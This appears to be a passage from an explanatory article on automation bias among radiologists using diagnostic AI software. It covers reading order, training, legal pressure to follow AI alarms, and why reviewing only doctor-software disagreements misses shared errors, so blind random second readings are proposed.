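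Reading the image before seeing the AI's result also takes longer. In the aneurysm study, the radiologists looked at the AI's marks before the original images, and the average reading time fell from 179 seconds to 136. A hospital short of radiologists probably bought the software for a saving like this. Reading the image first also works poorly when the software reorders the queue, because a radiologist who finds an X-ray moved to the top of the list already knows that the software flagged it.

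The evidence on training is limited. Sánchez cites a trial in which wrong AI advice still misled doctors trained in AI literacy, though the training may have reduced their mistakes. The cases doctors practise on may matter more than how much they know about AI. Dratsch's and Kim's teams both began by showing readers only correct AI results, which builds trust. A hospital could instead start with a set of its own X-rays that includes the software's typical mistakes. Gaube and colleagues propose something similar but did not test it.

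Dratsch has suggested showing the probability of each result, teaching users how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions, according to RSNA. The radiologists in Agarwal's study saw probabilities, instructions and 50 example cases, and still combined the evidence badly. Accountability may even make radiologists more likely to defer to the AI. Bernstein and colleagues think radiologists are reluctant to contradict a recorded AI result because doing so could count against them in a lawsuit. Two radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI alarm for legal reasons, even if they doubted it. To protect patients, a hospital would have to ensure that doctors face no greater risk when they overrule the software than when they agree with it.

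Brady and colleagues call for hospitals to keep monitoring AI tools after installing them. Reviewing every case in which the doctor and the software disagree is a natural way to do this, and a good way to find correct alerts that doctors have dismissed. It could also identify doctors who reject unusually many or unusually few findings. In the lung-clot study, some radiologists rejected half of the positive findings and others almost none.

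Automation bias leads doctors to agree with the software when it is wrong, so a review of their disagreements with it misses these errors. Suppose the software is wrong on 100 of 1,000 X-rays. The doctor corrects 60 of these errors, follows the other 40, and rejects 40 of the software's correct results. The review covers the 100 disagreements but none of the 40 X-rays that both got wrong, which are among the 900 on which they agreed. A random sample of 100 of those 900 would contain about four of the shared errors, and a second radiologist who could not see the AI result might find them.

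Waiting for later scans to reveal the mistakes would work less well. In the lung-clot study, only 3.8% of patients had another scan within 30 days. Among those whose radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the software did not flag, 54% of the later scans showed no clot according to either the radiologist or the software. The radiologist may have been wrong the first time, or treatment may have dissolved the clot. In a surge, a hospital may have no second radiologist available for blind readings, but it could save a random sample of X-rays each week and have someone read them when the wards are quieter.
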